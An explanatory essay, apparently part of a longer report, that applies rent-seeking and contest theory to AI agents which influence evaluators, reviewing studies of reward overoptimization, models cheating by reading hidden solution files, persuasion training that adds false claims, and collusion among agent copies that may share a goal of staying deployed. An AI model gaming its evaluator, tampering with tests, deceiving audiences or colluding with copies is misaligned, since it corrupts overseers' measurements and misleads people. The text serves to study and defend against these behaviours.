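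They also infer that distortion keeps growing as coverage falls, but their earlier proof shows only that some distortion exists. If the evaluator measured nothing, every index would equal 1 − λ and the agent would divide its effort as the principal wished, just as it would under the fixed wage. Suppose there are ten equally important dimensions, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the agent puts four times as much effort into each measured dimension as into each unmeasured one. Total quality is then 5.7 percent below the best possible if the evaluator measures three dimensions, but only 3.5 percent below if it measures one. The loss would be larger if the evaluator put more weight on the one dimension it still measured. Low coverage is therefore a reason to check for distortion, but it doesn't show how large the distortion is.

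Some evidence suggests that tests miss more interactions as a system grows. In *SpecBench*, visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the agent's performance. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and a result about larger programs may not apply to larger sets of tools.

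#### Whether one overall score could cover everything

Wang and Huang argue that giving the whole result one score, instead of listing all these dimensions, loses the most information, because the agent then gets only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is.

This answer is not convincing, because the principal's own objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. An agent trained on exactly that number would do exactly what the principal wanted. A score only has to rank results in the same order as the principal would, even if it doesn't describe every dimension. But a real evaluator misses things, and an overall score leaves out whatever the evaluator misses. On a long job with many tools, the evaluator may not be very good at noticing what matters.

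### The conjecture that capable agents degrade the evaluation

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as it is. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that above some level of capability, measured by the size of its budget, an agent enters a Campbell regime, in which it spends part of that budget on making its work harder to evaluate. When the budget is small, the first units of productive effort are so valuable that the agent spends everything on work. As the budget grows, further work adds less and less, until the agent gains more by spending the next unit of budget on weakening the evaluation. The agent's goals are the same in both regimes. The principal may then be worse off with a more capable agent, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

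They acknowledge that they have not proved there is a single threshold. They argue that the net benefit of manipulation is negative at low capability and positive at high capability, so it must be zero somewhere in between. But they have not proved that the net benefit keeps rising with capability. If it does not, it could turn negative again at some higher level, and there would be no single threshold.

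The conjecture also requires that the evaluator give credit for what it can no longer check, as a tired reader may do with a long and confident report. Without that credit, an agent that hid a dimension from the evaluator would lose reward, because every measured dimension adds to the agent's reward in the formula. The assumption is plausible, but Wang and Huang do not build it into the model.

### A worked example

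An invented example, which has no source in the literature, makes the threshold easier to see. An agent splits a budget B between work e and influence m, so that e + m = B. Its reward is

R = 2w√e + k·m

The first term is the agent's useful output, for which it gets fair credit, and w is how good the agent is at the work. The second term is rent, and k is the amount the agent gets per unit of influence.

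One more unit of work adds w/√e, which shrinks as the agent works more, while one more unit of influence always adds k. The agent therefore works until w/√e has fallen to k, which happens at e = (w/k)², and spends the rest of its budget on influence. With w at 10 and k at 2, the threshold is 25, so an agent with a budget of 20 only works. If its budget is 100, it puts 25 into work and 75 into influence, which earns it 250 instead of the 200 it would get from work alone but reduces its useful output from 200 to 100.

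| Case, with a budget of 100 | Threshold | Work | Influence | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10, k = 2 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Work return doubles (w = 20) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Influence return doubles (k = 4) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 50 |
| w = 10, k = 2, influence has diminishing returns | None | 96.2 | 3.8 | 196 |

The last row changes the second term to 2k√m, so that influence, like work, has diminishing returns. The agent then spends the same share of its budget on influence, k²/(w² + k²) or 3.8 percent, however large the budget is. The threshold disappears because it is always worth spending a little on influence, but never a lot. Diminishing returns are realistic where tone or length can impress an evaluator only so much. Constant returns are more likely where each unit of influence opens a new opportunity, for instance when an agent reports to many evaluators and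 can persuade each one separately.

Even with constant returns, the example does not produce a capability trap. As the budget grows, useful output levels off at 2w²/k, which is 100 with the starting numbers. The principal gains nothing from the extra capability and loses only the cost of the computing. Output falls only if influence also damages the evaluator, so that each further unit of influence gains the agent more. Suppose k equals B/50, where B is the budget, because a more capable agent can do more to confuse the evaluator. Output then peaks at about 159 with a budget of 63, and falls to 100 with a budget of 100 and 50 with a budget of 200.

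### Why weaker agents may seek more rent

A model of company politics gives the opposite prediction. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, a paper from 2000, consider a firm with two divisions. Each division manager splits his time between running the division and strengthening his position against the chief executive. He might attend conferences to attract outside offers, or keep the accounts so opaque that nobody could easily replace him. A manager who seeks rent spends time m on it, up to the point where

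g′(m) = γ·θ·f′(h − m)

Here h is his total time. The left side is what another hour of influence adds to the pay he can demand. The right side is what he loses by not running the division for that hour. This loss depends on the division's productivity θ, on how much an extra hour of work adds to output, f′, and on the share γ of the output that he enjoys personally. In a weak division θ is low, so he loses little by taking an hour away from work and spends more time on influence. A manager in a strong division also has less reason to seek influence because he already runs a profitable business with a large capital budget. Above a certain productivity, he spends no time on influence.

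The chief executive may then pay off the weak manager with investment instead of cash. Cash comes out of a budget she could spend on herself, while outside investors bear most of the cost of badly placed capital. The weaker division gets too much capital and the stronger one too little. An orchestrating agent that divides its operator's compute could make the same mistake, since it loses almost nothing by giving more to an insistent sub-agent.

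The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and Huang use a different notion of capability from Scharfstein and Stein. Wang and Huang raise the budget B and hold the returns fixed, which pushes an agent past a fixed threshold. Scharfstein and Stein raise productivity, the equivalent of w, which raises the threshold. The first theory fits an agent that gets more compute but no new skills, and the second fits one that becomes better at its job but no better at influence.

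Scharfstein and Stein also consider whether strength could help a manager gain influence. Managers in a thriving industry may find it easier to get outside offers, and if this effect is large enough, the stronger manager seeks more rent. They think their main result would usually still hold, because a manager who is content with a large budget has no reason to threaten to leave. This is less reassuring for AI agents, because the skill that lets a language model write a good program also helps it write a persuasive account of a bad one, and a model with plenty of reward may keep responding to more.

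### Production against appropriation

Another group of models asks who ends up with more when people can either produce things or take what others have produced. Trygve Haavelmo modeled this choice in 1954, but economists took little notice until Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others returned to it decades later. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard version. Two parties each divide their resources between production and "guns", which stand for any effort to capture output. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each party's share of it depends on its share of the guns. If party 1 makes β₁ goods from a unit of resources and party 2 makes β₂, the ratio of their spending on guns is

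G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(r+1))

where r is the decisiveness of the contest. The party that is worse at producing buys more guns and gets the larger share, because each gun costs it fewer goods.

For instance, if each party has 60 units of resources, r is 1, and party 1 is four times as productive as party 2, then party 1 spends 25 units on guns and party 2 spends 50. Together they produce 150 goods, half of what they could have made without guns. Party 2 produces only 10 of those goods but takes 100 of them.

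Hirshleifer's *paradox of power* concerns parties that are equally productive but unequally rich. In its strong form, both spend the same amount on guns and end up with equal shares. With resources of 100 and 50, and r again at 1, each spends 37.5 on guns and receives 37.5 goods. Both are worse off than they would have been in peace, but the richer party loses far more. The strong form requires the poorer party to have enough resources to match the richer party's spending on guns. With r at 1, that means more than a third of the richer party's resources. In the weak form, fighting narrows the gap without closing it.

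These models apply most directly to agents that produce something together and compete for the credit. They include no authority that could stop the fighting, whereas an AI agent usually has an overseer who sets the rules. But *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) extends the argument to influence inside bureaucracies, where the "guns" are attempts to persuade. Skaperdas and Vaidya claim only that more productive parties tend to be rewarded less, and note that the party with the larger share may sometimes be the better producer too.

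The result also assumes that a unit of resources makes the same number of guns for everyone. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) gives groups separate efficiencies for producing and for fighting. If party 1 in the example were also four times as good at fighting, the parties would share the goods equally. If it were more than four times as good, it would get the larger share. In general, the party with a comparative advantage in fighting gets the larger share, even if it is worse at both fighting and producing. Hausken contrasts such models with rent-seeking models, in which rivals fight over a prize of fixed size and produce nothing.

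### What greater capability changes

Experiments show that language models tend to cheat more when the work is harder, as the models of weak managers and unproductive fighters would predict. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Wordle and two puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. The models could cheat by reading a hidden file with the solution or exploiting a bug in the game's code, and most did so more often as the games became harder. Raising the stakes had little effect, even when the prompt threatened to replace a model that lost, and two of the models cheated less under pressure. The worked example would predict no effect, since multiplying every reward by the same number leaves w/k unchanged. However, reading a hidden solution does not influence an evaluator, so these results bear more on when agents choose alternatives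 to honest work than on capture.

Many tricks seem to give a third kind of return, in which a fixed amount of effort earns full marks. Suppose that full marks are 100 points, that e units of honest work earn 20√e points up to that limit, and that rewriting the test script takes 4 units of effort. An agent with a budget of 16 units earns 80 points honestly and 100 by tampering. An agent with a budget of 25 earns 100 either way, so it gains nothing from tampering unless it has another use for the effort it saves. On a harder task, where e units of work earn only 10√e points, an agent needs a budget of 100 to earn full marks honestly. The temptation on such a task is greatest for an agent that can tamper but can't yet earn full marks honestly.

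This may help explain why stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench*. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests, though none closed the gap completely. Part of the gap is probably incompetence, because a weak model may fail to make its features work together even when it tries honestly. The finding is evidence against any simple rule that more capable models game their tests more, but it doesn't show that they would gain less from influencing a judge.

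By contrast, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed that larger models trained on flawed tests began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent, which suggests that the difference comes more from training than from size.

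Whether a more capable agent turns to influence depends on how fast capability raises the return to influence (k) relative to the return to work (w), and on the shape of those returns. If both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, as in the last row of the table, the agent's division of its budget changes only when k/w changes. If influence has constant returns, a larger budget favors influence even when k and w grow at the same rate. An agent whose budget quadruples from 25 to 100 will keep working full-time only if w/k doubles from 5 to 10. The principal's useful output is easier to sustain than full-time work. Once the agent has passed the threshold, output falls only if k grows faster than the square of w, so a 50 percent improvement at the work is enough to offset a doubling of k.

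An overseer can therefore learn more from testing the returns to work and to influence separately than from a model's general ability. The overseer can give each new model extra budget on a task with a known correct result, then check how much of the gain in score comes from better work and how much from a more persuasive report. If the gain from persuasion grows faster from one model to the next, the overseer needs to strengthen the evaluator before giving the agent a larger budget.

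## Calculating the waste when several agents compete for one prize

An agent competing for a prize has to consider how much its rivals spend trying to win it. Suppose an orchestrating agent has a block of compute worth 100 to each of two worker agents, and gives it to the one that argues more convincingly that it needs the compute. Their arguments don't improve anyone's work. Each worker can raise its own chance of winning only by lowering the other's, and the loser can't recover what it spent.

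In 1980 Tullock modeled such a contest as a kind of lottery, in which spending buys tickets. If agent i spends x_i, its chance of winning is

p_i = x_i^r / Σ_j x_j^r

where the sum runs over all the rivals, including agent i, and r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 1, an agent that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. At r = 2, it wins four times in five.

The agent's expected gain is p_i·V − x_i, where V is the value of the prize. It keeps spending as long as the next unit adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. When n equal rivals all spend x, the next unit raises a rival's chance by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Spending stops when V times this amount equals 1, so each rival spends r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

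r(n − 1)V/n

| Rivals | r | Each spends | Total | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 150 | −25 |

At r = 1, two agents spend half the prize's value between them. If both spent nothing, each would still have an even chance of winning, but either could then win for certain by spending a little. With ten agents and a prize worth 100, each spends only 9 but together they waste 90, so an overseer who looked at one agent at a time would not see excessive spending. An evaluator that reliably picks the more persuasive report makes r high, so careful comparison increases the waste unless the evaluator compares the work itself.

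### When the formula predicts more waste than the prize is worth

Sensible rivals would not spend the amounts in the last row of the table, because each would lose 25 on average and do better by spending nothing. But if one agent spent nothing, its rival could cut spending almost to zero and still win, and the first agent would then gain by outspending it. So no fixed pair of amounts is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no rival can gain by changing its own spending alone. As *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) sets out, the formula works only while r is no higher than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.11 for ten. Beyond that limit, the rivals keep nothing on average.

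The literature repeatedly raised the possibility of overdissipation, in which rivals spend more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, settled the question for two rivals. An equilibrium does exist at r = 3, but in *mixed strategies*, where each rival picks its spending at random, with probabilities that leave the other no way to do better. In one of their examples, the prize is worth 3 units and rivals spend in whole units. Each spends nothing one time in seven, 1 unit three times in seven, and 2 units three times in seven. Together they waste an average of 86 percent of the prize. In 18 percent of contests both spend 2, for a total of 4, which exceeds the prize.

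Baye and colleagues proved that total spending can exceed the prize by chance but never on average, whatever the value of r. Each rival can choose to spend nothing, so in equilibrium neither loses on average. Their expected gains add up to the prize minus their average total spending, and since neither gain is negative, that spending cannot exceed the prize. The waste also has a lower limit when r is above 2. If the prize is worth Q of the smallest units that a rival can spend, equal rivals who follow the same strategy waste on average at least 1 − 2/Q of it, which is 97.5 percent when Q is 80. As the units get smaller, the average waste approaches the whole prize.

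The proof assumes that rivals pay for their own efforts, which AI agents may not do. Ten agents that have budgets of 20 each and lose nothing by competing will spend 200 on a prize worth 100, at their operator's expense.

### When the highest spender always wins

As r approaches infinity, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. An evaluator that ranks several reports and rewards only the top one creates a contest close to this. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that equal rivals in such an auction together waste, on average, the full value of the prize, whether there are two of them or twenty. Economists had previously derived that result only for large numbers of rivals.

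The rivals in such an auction again choose their bids at random, because a rival could top any fixed bid by a little. The chance that a rival spends no more than x is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). Two rivals competing for 100 each pick any amount from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood and spend 50 on average. Ten rivals spend 10 each on average, but each spends less than 0.2 half the time and occasionally spends a great deal, so an overseer who sampled a few typical reports would miss most of the effort.

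Rivals waste less when they value the prize differently. Hillman and Long explain a result that Hillman and John Riley published in 1989. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one agent and 40 to another. The weaker agent will never bid more than 40, so the stronger has no reason to either. The stronger agent bids any amount from 0 to 40 with equal likelihood, for an average of 20. The weaker agent stays out 60 percent of the time and otherwise bids in the same way, for an overall average of 8. Together they spend 28 on average. The stronger agent wins 80 percent of the time and gains an average of 60 after subtracting its bids, which is what it could get for certain by bidding just over 40. Any further rivals who want the prize less than these two do not compete at all, so a long list of applicants does not prove that a contest is open.

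Rivals may also not know how much the others value the prize. Hillman and Long analyze a contest between two rivals that each know only their own valuation. If all valuations from 0 to 100 are equally likely, a rival that values the prize at v spends v²/200, which is 32 for a valuation of 80 and 2 for a valuation of 20. The rival that values the prize more always wins, which economists call efficient. For an overseer, this outcome is efficient only if the agent that gains most from extra compute would also do the most useful work with it.

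### Unequal rivals and capture

Agents that want the prize equally can still differ in how good they are at influence. In a contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, suppose that influence costs one agent a quarter of what it costs its rival. Each agent buys influence until the next unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. Both then spend the same amount, p(1 − p)V, where p is the stronger agent's chance of winning and V is the prize. The stronger agent gets four times as much influence for that amount, so it wins 80 percent of the time. Each agent spends 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 between equals.

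| Cost of influence to the stronger agent, relative to its rival | Chance that it wins | Total spending | It keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| One half | 67% | 44 | 44 |
| One quarter | 80% | 32 | 64 |
| One ninth | 90% | 18 | 81 |
| One ninety-ninth | 99% | 2 | 98 |

Total spending is 2p(1 − p)V, which is highest when the agents are evenly matched and approaches zero as one becomes certain to win. Waste is therefore a poor measure of capture. The bottom row has the least influence effort, even though in that row one agent's skill at persuasion almost determines who wins.

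The agents' spending on influence is only part of the waste, because the principal also loses output when the prize goes to the worse producer. Suppose one agent would produce g less with the compute than its rival. If the two are equally good at influence, the worse producer wins half the time, and the principal loses 0.5g on average. If the worse producer is more persuasive and wins 80 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.8g. Adding the agents' spending gives a total of 50 + 0.5g in the first case and 32 + 0.8g in the second, so the unequal contest does more harm once g exceeds 60, even though the agents spend less on it.

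Hillman and Long note that people also use up resources defending themselves against becoming the source of someone else's rent. For an overseer of AI agents, this defense includes second reviewers, audits and the time it takes to read the rivals' arguments. If an overseer spends 30 on checks and this cuts the agents' spending from 50 to 10, the total falls only from 50 to 40. The checks may still be worth it if they also send the prize to the better producer.

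### More rivals, and rivals that take turns

Hillman and Long report that, under very general assumptions, waste approaches the whole prize if anyone may enter. At r = 1, each of n rivals expects to keep V/n², so newcomers have a reason to join until this falls to the cost of joining. If joining costs 1, ten rivals take part and use up the whole prize of 100, spending 90 on influence and 10 on joining. Krueger's importers had to travel or move to the capital, but starting another copy of an AI agent costs very little. If joining costs 0.01, a hundred rivals take part and each spends about 1.

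An agent that can start copies of itself might also enter the same contest several times. At r = 1 it gains nothing from this, because ten reports that each take 1 unit of effort count as much as one report that takes 10. At r = 0.5 the ten reports count about three times as much as the one. An allocator that deliberately gives little weight to differences in effort would therefore need to ensure that each agent enters only once.

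Sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. Hillman and Long point out that an attack on one rival benefits all the other contestants as well as the attacker, but only the attacker spends resources and takes the risk. When there are only two contestants, the attacker gets the whole benefit.

Tullock's formula also assumes that rivals choose their spending at the same time. Agents that post their requests for compute to a shared log, one after another, can see what the earlier ones have spent. With two rivals, taking turns makes no difference at r = 1. With more, *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that a small number is enough to dissipate almost the whole prize, whereas in the standard model it takes an unrealistically large number. Solving Tullock's contest backward from the last mover gives total spending of 79 with three rivals and 91 with four, compared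 with 67 and 75 when they act simultaneously. Four agents taking turns waste about as much as ten acting at once. Early movers spend more to discourage those who follow, so the three rivals spend 36, 26 and 17 in turn.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies two rivals who compete over a long series of rounds, with one as the incumbent and the other trying to take its place. If the incumbent's advantage is large enough, total spending approaches the value of the prize, or full dissipation, as the number of rounds grows. The incumbent has much to lose by becoming the challenger, and the challenger has reason to keep trying because the lead is almost certain to change hands over many rounds. An advantage that lowers waste in a single contest can therefore raise it over a long series, such as when agents compete every week to be the one an operator relies on.

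### What people spend in laboratories and in politics

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt tested Tullock's contest on people in 1989, with a prize of $8. At r = 1, where the formula predicts that two rivals will waste 50 percent of the prize, their subjects wasted 56 percent. At r = 3 they wasted 84 percent, far below the 150 percent that Millner and Pratt took as the theory's prediction. Baye and colleagues showed that the correct prediction was at least 97.5 percent, or about 94 percent after allowing for the way the experimenters rounded payments. The observed 84 percent does not differ significantly from 94 percent, and Baye and colleagues suspected that a dislike of risk explained the remaining gap.

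These subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but people in laboratory contests often spend more than that. Hillman and Long cite two 2015 surveys on this point, one by Roman Sheremeta and one by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Sheremeta. They add that rivals will spend more than the whole prize only if emotion or some kind of irrationality affects them. Results are especially scattered in all-pay auctions. Hillman and Samet quote Tollison's remark that bids in such experiments were "all over the board", which is to be expected if people choose their bids at random.

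Outside the laboratory, the puzzle is instead why rivals spend so little. Tullock observed that spending on lobbying was small compared with the rents that governments could hand out, and he doubted that rivals usually spent as much in total as the prize was worth. Hillman and Long give his two explanations.

Politicians who answer to voters and a free press cannot simply give money away, so they have to disguise the gift, which makes it inefficient. In Tullock's example, a city runs nearly empty buses on pointless routes because it could not openly pay the drivers for doing nothing. Rivals spend less on seeking such rents, but the public pays for the empty buses. An orchestrating agent whose decisions people review might likewise favor a worker by assigning it unnecessary tasks instead of giving it idle compute. An audit of the effort workers spend on influence would then find little, and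 the waste would be in the unnecessary tasks.

This restraint is absent when one official decides in private. Hillman and Long expect more rent-seeking in autocracies, partly because rivals need to persuade only the ruler or someone close to the ruler, while in a democracy they may have to persuade whole committees. An orchestrating agent that divides compute case by case, with nobody reading its decisions, is in the autocrat's position.

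Tullock's other explanation for low lobbying spending is that groups do most of the lobbying in rich democracies, and every member of a group enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped. Each member therefore prefers to leave the effort to the others. Tullock's contest model also predicts low spending when one side is much better at influence, so low spending alone does not show that little capture is taking place.

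### Whether copies of one model would leave the effort to each other

Free-riding may restrain AI agents much less than it restrains firms. Suppose two groups of ten agents compete at r = 1 for a prize worth 10 to each member of the winning group, or 100 to the group. If each agent considers only its own benefit, each group spends only as much as a single agent with 10 at stake, and the two groups spend 5 in total. If both groups act as one, they spend 50. If only one group acts as one, it wins 91 percent of the time, but total spending is only about 9, so there is little visible sign of the capture.

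Whether copies of a model would act as one depends on what they want. Copies that each want a high score on their own task have the usual reason to free-ride, but if they all want their model to stay in deployment, they share a goal and none gains by withholding effort. Developers can also give agents a shared goal by accident if they train them as a team on a single joint score.

Two of the conditions that Hillman and Long describe also favor united action. Groups overcome free-riding if they can punish members who do not contribute, and agents that share files and assign each other tasks may have ways to do so. And if the first bit of effort is practically no burden to a member, every member contributes something and larger groups put in more effort in total. An agent that is already writing a report needs almost no extra effort to add a favorable sentence about a fellow copy. Finally,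 a copy can expect other copies to reason as it does, so it cannot count on them to do the work if it decides not to.

### How language models play contests

There is little direct evidence on whether language models overspend in contests as people do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, none of which used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

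*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing Tullock's contest with AI agents. Its agents, running on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of network capacity. The payoff formula is the same as Tullock's at r = 1, except that each agent gets a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. When the prompt told agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium bids. With two agents and a prize worth 2, each bids 0.5, so together they waste half the prize.

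In another prompt, agents read that there would be ten rounds and that lowering their bids together would save everyone money without changing their shares. The prompt also included advice to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish rivals that exploited them. Bids then fell sharply. In one round, an agent that had bid 0.1 against a rival's 0.2 calculated that it was earning 0.57, more than the 0.50 it had earned in equilibrium, and kept its bid low so that the rival would match it. If both bid 0.1, waste drops from 50 percent of the prize to 10 percent. Because the agents got both the idea and the strategy from the prompt, the experiment shows that they can collude when told how, but it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. When told only to maximize profit over many rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting bids.

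The agents also needed to see each other's bids to cooperate. When several agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its profit. Collusion among the rivals can both help and hurt an overseer. It saves the compute that they would have used to seek influence, but an allocator that learns something useful from their bids learns less when they agree to bid low.

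Models probably differ widely in how readily they would collude. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models played competitive games, including an all-pay auction, in much the same way, but in cooperation games their rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate also changed between versions, falling from 50 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8 to 57 percent across Google's Gemini Flash models. Some models stopped cooperating in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from above 54 percent in round nine to zero in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. An operator who replaces one version with another may therefore increase or reduce the waste in a contest.

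*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and language models play Colonel Blotto, a game in which rivals divide a fixed budget among several fronts and whoever commits more to a front wins it. Players in its tournaments divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. An agent that has to divide its effort among nine evaluators faces a similar problem. More than 200 people took part, and people took all of the top ten places even when strategies from popular language models were added. The best human entries gave most of the trips to a handful of states and a few to the others, while the models tended to submit simpler, stock divisions. The entries date from the autumn of 2025, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

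### Competing for audiences and buyers

In real competition, agents win by persuading someone, and training can strengthen whatever tactics persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between the messages, and training reinforced the one that most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

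Audiences preferred the trained models' messages to those of the untrained versions, by margins ranging from almost nothing to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. These became more common after training in nine of ten combinations of model and problem. The relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 percent, from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches. In the one exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though the posts became more popular.

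The best-known figures from this work, a 6.3 percent gain in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The results also do not establish that the false claims won over the audience. Qwen's sales pitches gained about half a point at most, while misrepresentation in them rose by 40 percent or more. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, so the added persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience.

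The trained models gained their lead over untrained rivals, and the experiment did not test what happens when both sellers train in the same way. By contest theory, each should then go back to winning half the time, but both would have the cost of training, and the market would contain more false claims. As in Tullock's contest, neither seller could safely stop unless the other did too.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, studied competition from the buyer's side. In its simulated market, agents acting for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with agents for up to 300 businesses, and placed orders. A customer gained only if the order met every requirement, and gained more if the price was low. The customer's agent is thus an allocator, and the businesses compete for its order. When given the three best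 matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

Customers' agents made worse choices when more businesses competed. When the agents received a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents given a longer list start conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early.

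All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality gave. A faster reply doesn't improve the meal, so effort spent on speed is influence effort except in the few cases where the customer is in a hurry. If the fastest reply nearly always wins, the businesses are in something close to an all-pay auction, and evenly matched ones could be expected to spend most of their profit on replying sooner. The experiment measured the bias but not that spending. An operator can easily check for the same bias by delaying the best offer and seeing whether the allocator still picks it.

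## Measuring how much of a model's reward is unearned

To find out how much of an agent's reward is unearned, an overseer needs a more trustworthy measure of the same work than the evaluator's score. Such a measure is usually too slow or expensive to use on every attempt, but a sample of attempts is enough to show how far the two measures have diverged.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to measure unearned reward. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model using only a small reward model's score, the *proxy reward*. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose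 for a time and then fell, which they called *overoptimization*.

The fall follows a regular curve. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, the gain in gold reward is

R = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast quality rises at first and β is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and has vanished when d reaches 4. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

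They think the fall happens mainly because training moves the model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in that set, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and training then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

### Rent and the capture index

Wang and colleagues turned the gap between the two scores into economic quantities. They put all scores on one scale, where zero is the average for the starting models' answers and one unit is a standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around that average. The rent on an answer is its proxy reward minus its gold reward. The *capture index* is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not confirm:

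capture index = 1 − Δgold / Δproxy

where Δ is the change since training began. Suppose the proxy reward rises from 0.2 to 2.2 while the gold reward rises from 0.3 to 1.5. The gains are 2.0 and 1.2, so the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0, or 0.4, and 40 percent of the improvement is rent. An index of 0 means that all the improvement is real, and an index above 1 means that quality fell. Wang and colleagues calculate the index only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25, because dividing by a very small gain gives erratic results.

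They define deadweight loss as the fall in gold reward from its peak to the end of training. If the gold reward in the example had reached 1.6 before ending at 1.5, the loss would have been 0.1. They smooth the curve first, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. In simulations with no real loss, the raw peak gave a loss of 0.09 and the smoothed peak gave 0.02.

Any imperfect evaluator produces a positive capture index, even if nothing exploits it, so the index does not detect capture despite its name. The evaluators that Wang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning gave scores that had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If both scores are normally distributed, choosing answers that the evaluator scores one standard deviation higher raises the gold reward by only about 0.7 standard deviations, so the index would be roughly 0.3 from measurement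 error alone. An overseer should therefore compare an index with this baseline as well as with zero.

### The testbed

Wang and colleagues used three small open models: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), and Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (about 1 billion each). Each belongs to a different family of models that share their pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. They made a writer of answers and a set of evaluators from each model.

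All the evaluators learned from one pool of comparisons, which contained equal numbers of answers from the three model families. The Qwen evaluators learned faster, picking the better answer 87 percent of the time after 20,000 comparisons, compared with about 80 percent for the other two families. Because this difference in skill could have looked like an effect of model family, Wang and colleagues trained some Qwen evaluators on only 3,000 comparisons, which lowered their accuracy to about the same level as the others.

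The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The two models' scores correlated at 0.925. As a check, two judges from a fourth family, Google's Gemma, compared pairs of answers and agreed with the gold reward about 86 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and measures before each experiment and logged every later change, so they had less room to choose a favorable measure afterwards.

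### What training gained

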